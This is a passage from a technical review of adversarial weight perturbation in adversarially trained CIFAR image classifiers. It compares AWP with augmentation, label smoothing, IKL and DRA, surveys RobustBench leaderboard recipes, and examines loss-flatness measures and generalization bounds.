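| CutMix | 91.08 | 62.81 | −0.54 |

Repeated runs have a spread of 0.12 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.17. Cutout and IDBH are therefore not detectably worse than the baseline, while the losses from AutoAugment and CutMix are probably real. In the earlier results, IDBH added 2.13 points to a PreAct ResNet-18 without added images, but here it added nothing.

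The work on hardness suggests that this is because a network training on a million images already has trouble fitting them all under attack, so harder images could push it further into underfitting. Li and Spratling found that the best augmentation strength depends heavily on how much the network can fit. The best Cutout patch was 20 by 20 pixels for the PreAct ResNet-18 but only 8 by 8 for a narrow WRN-34-1. More training images probably lower the best strength too, though these experiments don't show this directly.

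Weaker augmentation might therefore recover a small gain with EDM images, just as a smaller γ might for AWP.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class, which is 100% in ordinary training. With smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the usual version sets the target to 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. This discourages the network from becoming ever more confident about images it already classifies correctly.

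On a WRN-28-10 trained with a million EDM-generated images, Wang and colleagues found that label smoothing of 0.1 raised clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12% and AutoAttack accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35%. Smoothing of 0.2 gave nearly the same result, and 0.4 gave almost no gain in robust accuracy. The 0.52-point gain in AutoAttack accuracy at 0.1 is about three times the standard error for two single runs.

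A regularizer can therefore still help when a million generated images have removed robust overfitting. But without a matching test on the original images alone, we cannot tell whether 0.52 points is most of the gain label smoothing can provide or only a small part of it.

Increasing the TRADES weight β helped less in the same setting. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 62.32% at β = 2 to 63.35% at β = 5, then stayed about level up to β = 8. Clean accuracy fell throughout, from 92.46% to 90.25%. Raising β above 5 in this setting therefore lowers clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. AWP would be worth adding if it could raise robust accuracy beyond the level reached at β = 5.

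### Changes to the loss and the training labels

The improved Kullback–Leibler (IKL) loss modifies the term in TRADES that compares predictions on clean and attacked images. The usual Kullback–Leibler divergence has the same gradient as the sum of two simpler losses, a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels. IKL ensures that the squared error always contributes to training. It also uses information about each class as a whole, so the loss depends less on the network's prediction for a single image.

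Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR) instead replaces the training labels with softer ones, which it derives from the predictions of a running average of the same network.

Huang and colleagues compare both methods with their own, diffusion representation alignment (DRA). The table gives the change from the baseline, in percentage points, for each amount of generated data. The networks trained without generated images are WRN-34-10, and the others are WRN-28-10.

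| Method | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | None | +1.49 | −0.01 |
| IKL | None | +0.69 | +1.88 |
| IKL | 20 million | −0.28 | +0.44 |
| DRA | None | +4.56 | +2.44 |
| DRA | 1 million | +1.20 | +0.74 |
| DRA | 20 million | +0.73 | +0.55 |

With 20 million generated images, IKL kept about a quarter of its AutoAttack gain, and its small gain in clean accuracy became a small loss. The remaining gain did not extend to a weaker attack limit of 2/255, where IKL had gained 1.33 points without generated images but was 0.06 points below the baseline with them. Similarly, AWP with external data raised robust accuracy slightly but lowered clean accuracy, by far more than IKL did.

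The baseline for ADR, at 55.27%, is more than two points above the original TRADES network of the same size, so it may already include some of the benefit that ADR would give a weaker recipe. There is no ADR row for generated images, but Huang and colleagues report that both ADR and IKL trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy in that setting.

The comparison is less useful for deciding whether the gains from AWP and IKL add together. Huang and colleagues took the results for earlier methods from the original papers or measured them on released networks, and they don't state which of those networks used AWP. If the IKL network without generated images used AWP and the one with 20 million images did not, part of the 1.88-point gain would come from AWP, and IKL might have kept more than a quarter of its own gain. The two cases also differ in network and training length, so the share is only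 a rough guide.

### Aligning features with a diffusion model

DRA uses a diffusion model for more than making images. Inside such a model, the layers that remove noise compute features, which are lists of numbers that describe what an image contains. DRA trains the classifier to compute similar ones. For each training image it takes these steps:

1. Attack the image as usual and record the classifier's features for the attacked version.
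2. Add a little noise to the clean image and record the features that a frozen diffusion model computes for it.
3. Pass the classifier's features through a small extra network that translates them into the diffusion model's terms.
4. Add a penalty to the adversarial training loss that shrinks as the two sets of features become more similar.

The full loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}-\lambda\,\cos\big(g(h_{\text{attacked}}),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}\big)$$

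where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial training loss, $h$ stands for the features, $g$ is the extra network, and the cosine measures how closely the two sets of numbers point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1.2. The diffusion model is needed only during training, and on CIFAR-10 it adds about 4% to the training time.

DRA improved both clean and robust accuracy with every amount of generated data in the table, but its robust gain fell from 2.44 points to 0.55. The gains were larger on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, at 1.27 points with 20 million images and 0.72 with 50 million. Across the CIFAR-10 experiments, three repeated runs had standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.20 points, so even the smaller gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

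The method kept more of its gain on ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues started from pretrained networks and used an attack limit of 4/255. Adding four million generated images reduced the gain from 2.37 to 2.08 points for ConvNeXt-B and from 1.33 to 0.65 for ViT-B/16. The images alone improved the baselines by 4.9 and 3.3 points. Large gains from added data and from a regularizer can therefore be nearly additive on some networks.

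DRA probably keeps part of its gain because it gives the network something that more images don't. The researchers counted how many independent directions in a network's features they had to keep to preserve 99% of its clean accuracy. Adversarial training alone needed 14. Adding generated images lowered the number to 11, adding DRA raised it to 42, and adding both gave 15. Added images seem to make the features more compact, while DRA makes them more varied.

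A control experiment supports this reading. The researchers replaced the diffusion model's features with those of an ordinary classifier trained on equally noisy images. With a million generated images, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% baseline without alignment. The gain therefore depends on what the diffusion model has learned, and an arbitrary extra penalty on the features would not produce it.

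### Implications for AWP

On CIFAR-10 with the usual attack limit, the augmentations lost their whole gain on WRN-28-10, while IKL and DRA each kept about 23% of theirs with 20 million images. AWP added roughly three points to TRADES without added images. With millions of generated images, it would add nothing if it behaved like the augmentations, or about 0.6 or 0.7 points if it kept the same share of its gain as IKL and DRA. The RST results, 0.09 and 0.52 points, lie between these two estimates.

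This is a crude way to forecast AWP's gain, because the methods work differently. CutMix supplies more varied images, which a diffusion model can do better. DRA supplies features from another model. AWP changes which weights training arrives at, without adding images or features. Added images could make AWP unnecessary by leading the network to similarly flat weights, or AWP could still improve results when combined with them.

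Weight averaging seems to be the method most similar to AWP, and it still helped with external data. But its remaining gain may come from combining snapshots that make different mistakes, which AWP doesn't do. Even if the gain comes from flatness, weight averaging may already provide much of what AWP could add. Recipes for generated images already use weight averaging, and on the PreAct ResNet-18 it reduced AWP's gain from 1.93 points to 0.73.

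The effect of AWP could depend on the size of the network. CutMix, which like AWP makes the training images harder to fit, lowered robust accuracy on WRN-28-10 with external images but raised it on WRN-70-16. When Li and Spratling added AWP to IDBH and weight averaging, clean accuracy fell by 0.76 points on the PreAct ResNet-18 and by only 0.04 on the much wider WRN-34-10. With RST on WRN-28-10, AWP lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points. That drop might also be smaller on WRN-70-16, which would leave more room for a gain in robust accuracy.

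## What the leading RobustBench models use

None of the top RobustBench models whose full recipes are known trains with AWP. This is weaker evidence against AWP than the same number of independent models would provide, because most of these models follow one recipe and several reuse the same trained network. The leaderboard also doesn't isolate AWP's effect, since researchers choose training components for their own reasons and two entries rarely differ in only one of them.

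### CIFAR-100, April 2026

RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, in a copy dated 3 April 2026, has 38 entries for the 8/255 perturbation limit. The model by Wang and colleagues ranks first with 42.67% robust accuracy, and the top six entries all use 50 million generated images.

Several entries adapt an already trained network instead of training a new one. MeanSparse modifies the leading network by removing small variations in its features. MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing each combine a robust network with a more accurate but less robust one. The fourth-ranked entry uses the IKL loss. Lower-ranked entries include a 2020 network that Gowal and colleagues trained with external data, and XCiT, a vision transformer.

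In the table below, "unknown" means that neither the leaderboard's notes nor the papers covered here settle the point.

| Rank | Entry | Network | Added images | Loss | Weight averaging | AWP | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | TRADES | Yes | Not in the published recipe | 42.67 |
| 2 | MeanSparse | WRN-70-16 | As rank 1 | As rank 1 | As rank 1 | As rank 1 | 44.78 |
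| 3 | MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | Probably as rank 1 | Probably as rank 1 | Probably as rank 1 | 41.91 |
| 4 | IKL | WRN-28-10 | 50 million generated | IKL | Probably | Unknown | 39.18 |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 50 million generated | TRADES | Yes | Not in the published recipe | 38.83 |
| 6 | Adaptive smoothing | ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | Probably as rank 1 | Probably as rank 1 | Probably as rank 1 | 38.72 |
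| 7 | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | External | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 36.88 |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing | ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16 | Extra data, type not given | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 35.15 |
| 9 | XCiT | XCiT-L12 | Extra data, type not given | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 35.08 |
| 10 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | TRADES | Yes | No | 34.64 |

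MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack accuracy, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 42.25%. It ranks second because the leaderboard uses the lower figure.

Wang and colleagues name TRADES, weight averaging and label smoothing among their training settings. Their appendix gives details such as the attack's step size and the held-out images, but AWP appears in the paper only as an earlier result for comparison. It is unknown whether their released code includes AWP. If they had used it, leaving it out of the paper would be odd, since they report separate tests of batch size, label smoothing and β.

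### CIFAR-10, June 2026

For CIFAR-10, Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, gives the ranks of four entries as of June 2026. Three are in the top ten:

| Rank | Entry | Network | Generated images | Loss | Weight averaging | AWP | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | TRADES | Yes | No | 73.71 |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | TRADES | Yes | Not in the published recipe | 70.69 |
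| 9 | IKL | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | IKL | Probably | Unknown | 67.75 |

The fourth, at rank 43, is LAS-AT, which learns how to attack the images as training proceeds.

A modified WideResNet by Peng and colleagues, trained on 50 million generated images, scored 71.07% and probably also belongs between ranks 1 and 5. It is unknown whether it used AWP, or what the other top-ten entries used.

The highest AutoAttack accuracy on the CIFAR-10 table is the 75.28% that Bunzel lists, while the model in first place has 73.71%. The entry with 75.28% probably ranks lower because, as with MeanSparse on CIFAR-100, a stronger attack has since lowered its best known accuracy.

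AWP does appear further down. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of an older CIFAR-10 table, in which RST with AWP is 29th with 60.04% and plain RST is 32nd with 59.53%. These are the two networks behind the half-point gain that Wu, Xia and Wang reported. The two entries between them, at 59.66% and 59.64%, also used a WRN-28-10 and extra data. A much smaller network, a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on 100 million generated images, is 33rd with 58.63%, within a point and a half of RST with AWP.

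### Entries without added images

Half of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries use neither external nor generated images. The best of them, trained with IKL and AutoAugment data augmentation, ranks 13th with 32.52% robust accuracy.

At least four of these 19 entries use AWP. One is the original AWP network, in 30th place with 28.86%. Another, in 19th place with 31.20%, combines AWP with learnable boundary guided training, which uses an ordinary network's outputs to guide the robust one. The other two, in 18th and 33rd place, come from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, whose base algorithm is TRADES with AWP. The leaderboard's notes on those two don't mention AWP, so other entries without such a note may also have used it.

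Boundary guided training also allows a rough comparison on CIFAR-100, where there is little evidence about AWP. On WRN-34-10, the entry with AWP has 62.99% clean accuracy and 31.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 60.64% and 29.33% for the most robust entry without it. The 1.9-point gain in robust accuracy is within the one to three points that AWP adds on CIFAR-10 without extra images.

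However, AWP isn't the only difference between the two entries, as the one without it used a slightly smaller attack limit of 7.9/255. A third entry, which uses the same method and network and also lacks AWP, has 70.25% clean accuracy and 27.16% accuracy under AutoAttack. Other settings can therefore change robust accuracy by as much as AWP appears to.

The table also shows how much the added images have improved. With one million of the older generated images, a WRN-34-10 reached 31.15%, almost the same as boundary guided training with AWP and no added images. With 50 million EDM images, the shallower WRN-28-10 reached 38.83%. None of the listed models' notes mention combining AWP with images of that quality.

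### The scaling study behind the CIFAR-10 leader

Bartoldson and colleagues took their training settings from Wang and colleagues, including TRADES with β = 5, weight averaging and label smoothing of 0.1. They then searched for better batch sizes and learning rates, and used their fitted scaling formulas to choose the sizes of the network and the training set.

According to those formulas, the earlier WRN-70-16 was too large for the number of images it had trained on. This was tested with a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million and trained on more images with the same total compute. It reached 71.59%, 0.9 points more than the larger network. Another model, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

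The current first-place model is a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million generated samples, drawn from 300 million different images, with one original image for every seven generated ones. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Bartoldson and colleagues neither mention nor test AWP, and their accounting of the computation all but rules out its use. They measured one training update at 27 times the cost of running the network forward once, and itemized it:

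- ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a gradient for the image (20 units);
- one forward pass for the clean prediction that the attack tries to change (1 unit);
- the TRADES loss, with two forward passes and a double-sized backward pass for the weights (6 units).

AWP would need a second weight gradient of the TRADES loss, for about six more units. The measured total leaves no room for it.

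In the study, networks with under 100 million weights underfitted when trained on large sets of good images, so the researchers left those runs out when fitting their formulas. AWP seems a poor match for such runs because it further reduces the fit to the training data. One of the formulas allows for overfitting that starts sooner with poorer images. A large network trained for a long time on mediocre images may therefore be better suited to AWP, though nobody seems to have tried this.

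The researchers' formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming they would have classified correctly every image the network got right. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labeled class. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. No regularizer should therefore be expected to fix all the errors that the top models still make.

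### A vision transformer trained with the same recipe

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues changed the network but kept most of the training recipe. They used the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues released, with TRADES, label smoothing and weight averaging. They replaced the usual optimizer with Lion because the transformer trained badly without it. Lion made little difference to a WRN-28-10 (67.42% against 67.31%), so the optimizer alone doesn't explain their results.

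| Network | Weights (millions) | Epochs | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The last result is 1.26 points above the score of the top CIFAR-10 model in June 2026. The larger transformer's 44.07% on CIFAR-100 is also above the leader's score, but it isn't in the April table, so the leaderboard can miss the strongest published results.

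Wu, Song and colleagues didn't test AWP either, but they did vary label smoothing and the TRADES weight β while training with 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs. Label smoothing of 0.1 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.52% to 71.07%, about the same gain as on a WRN-28-10 with one million images. The best β was 3, which gave 71.31%, compared with a best value of 5 for WideResNets. The best AWP size limit γ could well differ between transformers and WideResNets too, so reusing 0.005 on a transformer might underestimate AWP's benefit.

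The transformer also depended heavily on the generated images. In 1,000-epoch runs, its accuracy under PGD-40 was 56.9% with the original images alone and 73.8% when 90% of each batch was generated. Wu, Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the transformer's tendency to overfit small datasets. AWP might help such a network when few added images are available, but the results in the table above come from a different setting.

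### Why the absence of AWP proves little

Huang and colleagues note that the scaling study, the IKL work and the vision transformer study all build on the recipe of Wang and colleagues. That recipe follows the setup and code of Rebuffi and colleagues, but with better images. Later models can therefore inherit a decision made in one laboratory. The top six CIFAR-100 entries all do without AWP, but they are closer to one case than to six independent ones, because a single paper supplied either the recipe or the trained network for all of them.

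The entries also differ in size and compute. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the best models are often very large and trained by industrial laboratories with big budgets. On CIFAR-100, the original AWP entry is a WRN-34-10 trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, while the leader is a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million more images. The 13.8-point gap between them therefore doesn't measure what AWP would add to the larger run.

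AWP's absence may still be evidence that it does not reliably add half a point to this recipe. Peng and colleagues took first place on CIFAR-10 with a lead of only 0.38 points over Wang and colleagues, and AWP was already well known by then. Anyone who reliably gained half a point from it would have had a good reason to submit the result.

But testing AWP with this recipe takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues report 9.93 minutes per epoch on eight A100 GPUs, so their 2,000-epoch WRN-70-16 run took about two weeks. A proper test would need several such runs to tune γ, and researchers seldom publish a failed attempt to add an old method to a new recipe. The missing entries are therefore only weak evidence against a large, easily obtained gain. They are also consistent with a small gain, no gain, a loss, or nobody having tried.

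Rerunning part of the scaling study's grid with AWP, on networks of a few sizes, would be more informative than adding more RobustBench entries. It would help show whether the gain from AWP shrinks with more training images and grows with larger networks.

### AWP or longer training

AWP may add more time than the 8% reported for it. With TRADES, the operation count above gives 6 extra units on top of 27, or 22%. For plain adversarial training, the same method gives 3 extra units on top of 23, or 13%.

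The lower reported figure may come from how the attack was programmed. If the code also computes weight gradients during the attack and then discards them, each attack step takes three units of computation instead of two, so AWP accounts for a smaller share of the total. Actual times also depend on memory and hardware, so 8% to 22% is best treated as a plausible range.

The table shows the estimated gain from spending the same time on more epochs, assuming that each doubling of the training length adds the same gain within the range shown. The WRN-28-10 figures come from Wang and colleagues, who used 20 million generated images, and the transformer figures come from Wu, Song and colleagues, who used 50 million.

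| Network | Epochs | AutoAttack gain per doubling (points) | Gain from 8% more training | Gain from 22% more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 400 to 800 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| WRN-28-10 | 800 to 1,600 | 1.48 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,600 to 2,400 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 to 6,000 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 to 10,000 | 1.21 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The scaling formula gives a similar estimate for the CIFAR-10 leader. The part of the loss that more images can reduce is $B/D^{0.23}$, where $D$ is the number of images. With the fitted constants and 500 million images, this part is about 0.075, and increasing $D$ by 22% lowers it by about 0.0034. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy rises by about 0.75 points for each 0.01 drop in the loss, so the gain would be about 0.25 points. With 8% more images, it would be about 0.1 points.

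AWP's two measured gains with RST were about 0.1 and 0.5 points. If its gain with generated images is near 0.5 points, AWP is a better use of time than training for more epochs, except in the shortest WRN-28-10 runs if it adds the full 22% to training time. If the gain is near 0.1 points, AWP is worth the full 22% only for the WRN-28-10 beyond 1,600 epochs. The large transformer was still improving at 10,000 epochs, so AWP would need to produce a larger gain there to justify the extra time.

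## Measurements of flatness and explanations of the smaller gain

AWP adds about three points of AutoAttack accuracy to TRADES without added images, but half a point or less to RST. The perturbation may be too strong for training with so many images, although neither group that tested AWP with RST reports trying a weaker one. This fits the evidence better than the simplest explanation, which is that external images already flatten the adversarial loss and leave little for AWP to flatten. On a small network, external images did flatten the loss more than AWP did, but on a wide network the loss was sharper after training with RST than with AWP. AWP also lowered RST's clean accuracy, which would be very unlikely if the loss were already flat.

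### Moving the weights and recording the loss

To measure flatness, researchers change a trained network's weights and record how much the adversarial loss rises. Wu and colleagues move the weights along a random direction $d$ and plot

$$g(\alpha)=\rho(\theta+\alpha d)$$

for a range of distances $\alpha$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every weight.
2. Rescale these numbers filter by filter (a filter is a small block of weights within a layer), so that each block has the same norm as the matching block in the network.
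3. For each $\alpha$, add $\alpha d$ to the weights and run PGD afresh against the changed network.
4. Record the average loss on the attacked images.

Two earlier studies skipped the fresh attack in step 3 and reused adversarial images made for the original weights. Those images are less effective against the changed network, so the measured loss is too low. Neither study found the expected link between flatness and robust generalization. With fresh attacks, ten random directions gave loss curves of nearly the same shape.

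Step 2 rescales the direction for the same reason that AWP sets its limit relative to the size of each layer's weights. In the supplementary material for *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele halved and, separately, doubled the convolutional weights of one network, which left its predictions essentially unchanged. The largest curvature of its loss went from 1,990 to 7,936 with the halved weights and to 505 with the doubled ones. A flatness measure that scaled weight changes to the size of each layer's weights barely changed.

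### RST is flatter than plain adversarial training even without AWP

On a PreAct ResNet-18, Wu and colleagues found that the loss stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked, then became sharper as the robust generalization gap widened. They saw the same pattern with two other architectures, two other datasets, the $L_2$ limit and two other learning-rate schedules.

"Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization" compares plain adversarial training with TRADES, MART, RST and early stopping, all without AWP. The other four had a flatter loss and a smaller gap between training and test robustness than plain adversarial training, and methods with a flatter loss had a smaller gap. RST trains on external images, so such images can flatten the loss without weight perturbation.

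The early-stopped network was the flattest but not the most robust. Its robust accuracy on the training images was about 20 points lower than the fully trained network's. Wu and colleagues conclude that flatness improves test accuracy only if the network has also learned its training images well. They show the comparison as curves, without a number for each network, so we can't tell from it how much further AWP could flatten a network trained with RST.

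### Flatness with AWP and with external images

Stutz and colleagues put numbers on flatness with two measures:

$$\text{average rise}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\rho(\theta+\nu)\big]-\rho(\theta),\qquad \text{worst-case rise}=\max_{\nu}\rho(\theta+\nu)-\rho(\theta)$$

The norm of the change $\nu$ in each layer may be at most a fraction $\xi$ of the norm of that layer's weights. To measure the average rise in loss, they drew ten random changes with $\xi=0.5$. To measure the worst-case rise, they searched jointly for the weights and images that raise the loss most, with $\xi=0.003$ in their full results. A smaller rise means a flatter loss. They computed both measures on test images, whereas Wu and colleagues drew their curves from training images.

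They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in more than 70 ways, varying the loss, augmentation, learning rate and activation function, among other things. Across these networks, the adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with the average rise and 0.54 with the worst-case rise. Much of the first correlation may reflect how badly each network overfitted, because they trained most of the networks without early stopping, and overfitting both raises the test loss and sharpens the landscape. The worst-case measure is also noisy, since retraining the baseline changed it from 6.49 to 5.1.

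This study tested AWP and external images only in separate runs. The robust accuracies below are percentages under AutoAttack, measured at the end of training unless marked otherwise. The gap is in percentage points.

| Training | Robust, test | Robust, test, early-stopped | Robust, training | Gap | Average rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 | 45.4 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 1.22 | 6.49 |
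| AWP, γ = 0.001 | 41.3 | 45.4 | 81.7 | 40.4 | 1.44 | 13.82 |
| AWP, γ = 0.005 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 68.2 | 23.2 | 0.54 | 4.46 |
| AWP, γ = 0.01 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 56.9 | 11.2 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| 500,000 external images | 51.1 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 5.7 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

External images alone made the loss at least as flat as the strongest AWP setting did, which is the best evidence that the two methods overlap. But flatness doesn't explain all of the images' effect on robustness. The last two networks have almost the same average rise and the same robust accuracy on training images, yet the one trained with external images has 5.4 points higher robust accuracy on the test set.

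Several flatter networks were less robust. Training with half the labels replaced at random gave an average rise of 0.16 and a worst-case rise of 0.13, both far below the figures for external images, but robust accuracy was only 44.6%. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' warning about early stopping.

The table also shows why AWP can improve robust test accuracy less when the gap is small. At γ = 0.01, AWP lowered robust training accuracy by 32.4 points but narrowed the gap by 40.9, so robust test accuracy rose by 8.5 points. With external images, the gap is only 5.7 points. If AWP lowered training accuracy by more than that, test accuracy would fall even if the gap closed completely.

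### The wide networks

Stutz and colleagues also measured networks that other groups had released, three of which are directly relevant to the RST comparisons. The published clean accuracies show that these three are the original TRADES network, TRADES with AWP, and RST without AWP.

| Network | Robust, test (%) | Robust, training (%) | Gap (points) | Average rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
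| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 53.6 | 66.4 | 12.8 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| TRADES with AWP, WRN-34-10 | 56.1 | 83.5 | 27.4 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| RST, WRN-28-10 | 59.2 | 80.8 | 21.6 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Here the RST network is sharper than the AWP network on both measures, the reverse of the ResNet-18 result, and it isn't clearly flatter than the plain TRADES network. These are single networks with different depths and training schedules, tested on 1,000 images, so the exact differences mean little. Still, a WRN-28-10 trained with RST seems to have considerable sharpness left for AWP to reduce.

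The AWP network has a much larger gap than plain TRADES, despite its flatter loss and better test accuracy. Its robust accuracy on the training images is 83.5%, compared with 66.4% for TRADES. Because the original TRADES network stopped training early, this supports the earlier suggestion that AWP gains its extra points by making later training useful. It also means that AWP doesn't always lower training accuracy relative to an early-stopped network.

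### Flatness as a predictor across 1,344 networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested how well flatness and other measures predict the robust generalization gap. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, crossing three architectures with four training methods, four batch sizes and several yes-or-no choices. Two of those choices were whether to use AWP and whether to add the external images that RST uses. A full cross gives 336 networks with both, 288 of them adversarially trained. All AWP runs used γ = 0.005.

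Their main statistic is Kendall's rank correlation. It compares networks two at a time, scoring 1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, then averages the scores. If flatness explained robust generalization, sharper networks should have larger gaps and the correlation should be clearly positive. For these measures, a higher value means a sharper loss:

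| Measure | Correlation with the gap | Correlation with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise, as defined by Stutz and colleagues | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Worst-case rise on clean images | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Worst-case rise on attacked images | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sensitivity of accuracy under attack to random weight changes | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Only the last measure correlates with the gap in the expected direction, and Kim and colleagues attribute this mostly to its ability to separate adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones. When they kept only networks that fitted the attacked training images reasonably well, this measure's correlation with the gap fell to 0.26, and the average rise's correlation weakened to −0.15.

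The two studies agree more than they seem to, since in both a larger average rise in loss goes with worse robustness on test images. Kim and colleagues found that a larger rise doesn't go with a larger gap between training and test robustness, but they measured flatness on training images, which an overfitted network classifies with high confidence. Their collection also includes ordinary networks, which have a small gap because they have almost no robustness on either set of images.

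AWP and external data both narrow the gap, but the average rise doesn't reliably track that change. The correlation between the average rise and the gap was −0.35 both among networks with external images and among those without them. Among the networks that fitted the training images reasonably well, the correlation averaged 0.14 when only the use of AWP changed and −0.27 when only the external data changed, with standard deviations near 0.8.

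Work on ordinary training gives another reason for caution. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found that measures that predict generalization in some settings can fail when training set size changes, and *Position* (2025) argues that many such measures are fragile. This problem could easily affect a comparison between networks trained on 50,000 and 550,000 images.

The adversarial loss on the training images predicted the gap much better than flatness did, and the gap tended to be larger when the loss was lower (correlation −0.78). Robust test accuracy was highest when this loss was between about 0.5 and 1.0, so a network can fit its training images too closely or not closely enough.

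### The generalization bound

Wu and colleagues support AWP with a bound from *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017). Let $\rho$ now be the share of attacked training images that the network gets wrong, $u$ a random change to the weights and $n$ the number of training images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error on new attacked images, averaged over $u$, is at most

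$$\rho(\theta)+\big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(\theta+u)]-\rho(\theta)\big\}+4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(K+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

where $K$ is constant if the size of $u$ is a fixed fraction of the size of the weights. The first term is the training error, the second is the flatness term, and only the third contains $n$. Going from 50,000 to 550,000 images cuts the third term to about a third of its size. AWP acts on the flatness term, by reducing the worst-case rise, which is at least as large as the average one. More images therefore shrink a different part of the bound from the part that AWP shrinks, and nothing in the formula makes the flatness term vanish as $n$ grows. Whether added images also flatten the loss is a question for experiments. The bound also assumes that the training images are independent draws from the same source as the test images, which isn't true of external images with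 guessed labels or of samples from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. Even where it applies, it is only an upper limit, so a smaller bound need not mean a smaller error.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The explanations overlap, but they differ in what should happen when researchers change the network, the training length or γ.

| Explanation | Larger network | Longer training | Smaller γ |
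|---|---|---|---|
| Added images have already flattened the loss | AWP helps more if the closer fit makes the loss sharper | The same | Little change, because AWP has little effect anyway |
| The network underfits, so AWP costs it training accuracy | AWP helps more | AWP helps more, until the network fits well | Less harm, but no AWP at all is best while underfitting lasts |
| γ was tuned for the small dataset | The old γ may suit the network better | The old γ may suit the network better | AWP helps more |

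All three explanations are consistent with AWP helping more on a larger network or in a longer run. Changing only those settings would therefore show when AWP is useful, but not which explanation is correct. Varying γ would be more informative, especially if the researchers also recorded clean and robust accuracy on the training images.

### Has the added data already flattened the loss?

The ResNet-18 results fit this explanation well. External images gave a flatter loss than AWP and left a gap of less than six points.

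This explanation works less well for the WRN-28-10, the network on which AWP's small gain with RST was measured, because the released RST network was sharper than the one trained with AWP. It also doesn't easily explain why AWP lowered RST's clean accuracy. On a flat loss, the gradient at the perturbed weights should be nearly the same as at the original ones, so AWP should change the trained network very little. AWP clearly still had an effect, and part of that effect was harmful.

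Flattening that occurs without weight perturbation may still explain some of the smaller gain. This flattening would explain more of the difference on small networks, or with so many images that the network can't fit any of them closely.

### Does the network underfit?

If a network can't fit all its training images under attack, also requiring it to resist weight changes could lower its training accuracy by more than it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. AWP lowered clean accuracy with RST, which fits this explanation, since it slightly raised clean accuracy when the same two groups used TRADES without added images.

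The adversarial loss on the original training images roughly indicates how much further each network could be constrained without harm. For the ResNet-18 with external images it was 0.94, close to the upper end of the range in which Kim and colleagues found the best test accuracy, so a constraint that raised it further could easily do harm. For the released RST network, a WRN-28-10, it was 0.62, well inside the range, and the network classified 80.8% of attacked training images correctly. This network therefore doesn't seem to underfit the original images. It could still underfit the external ones, which are ten times as numerous and sometimes mislabeled, but these measurements don't cover them.

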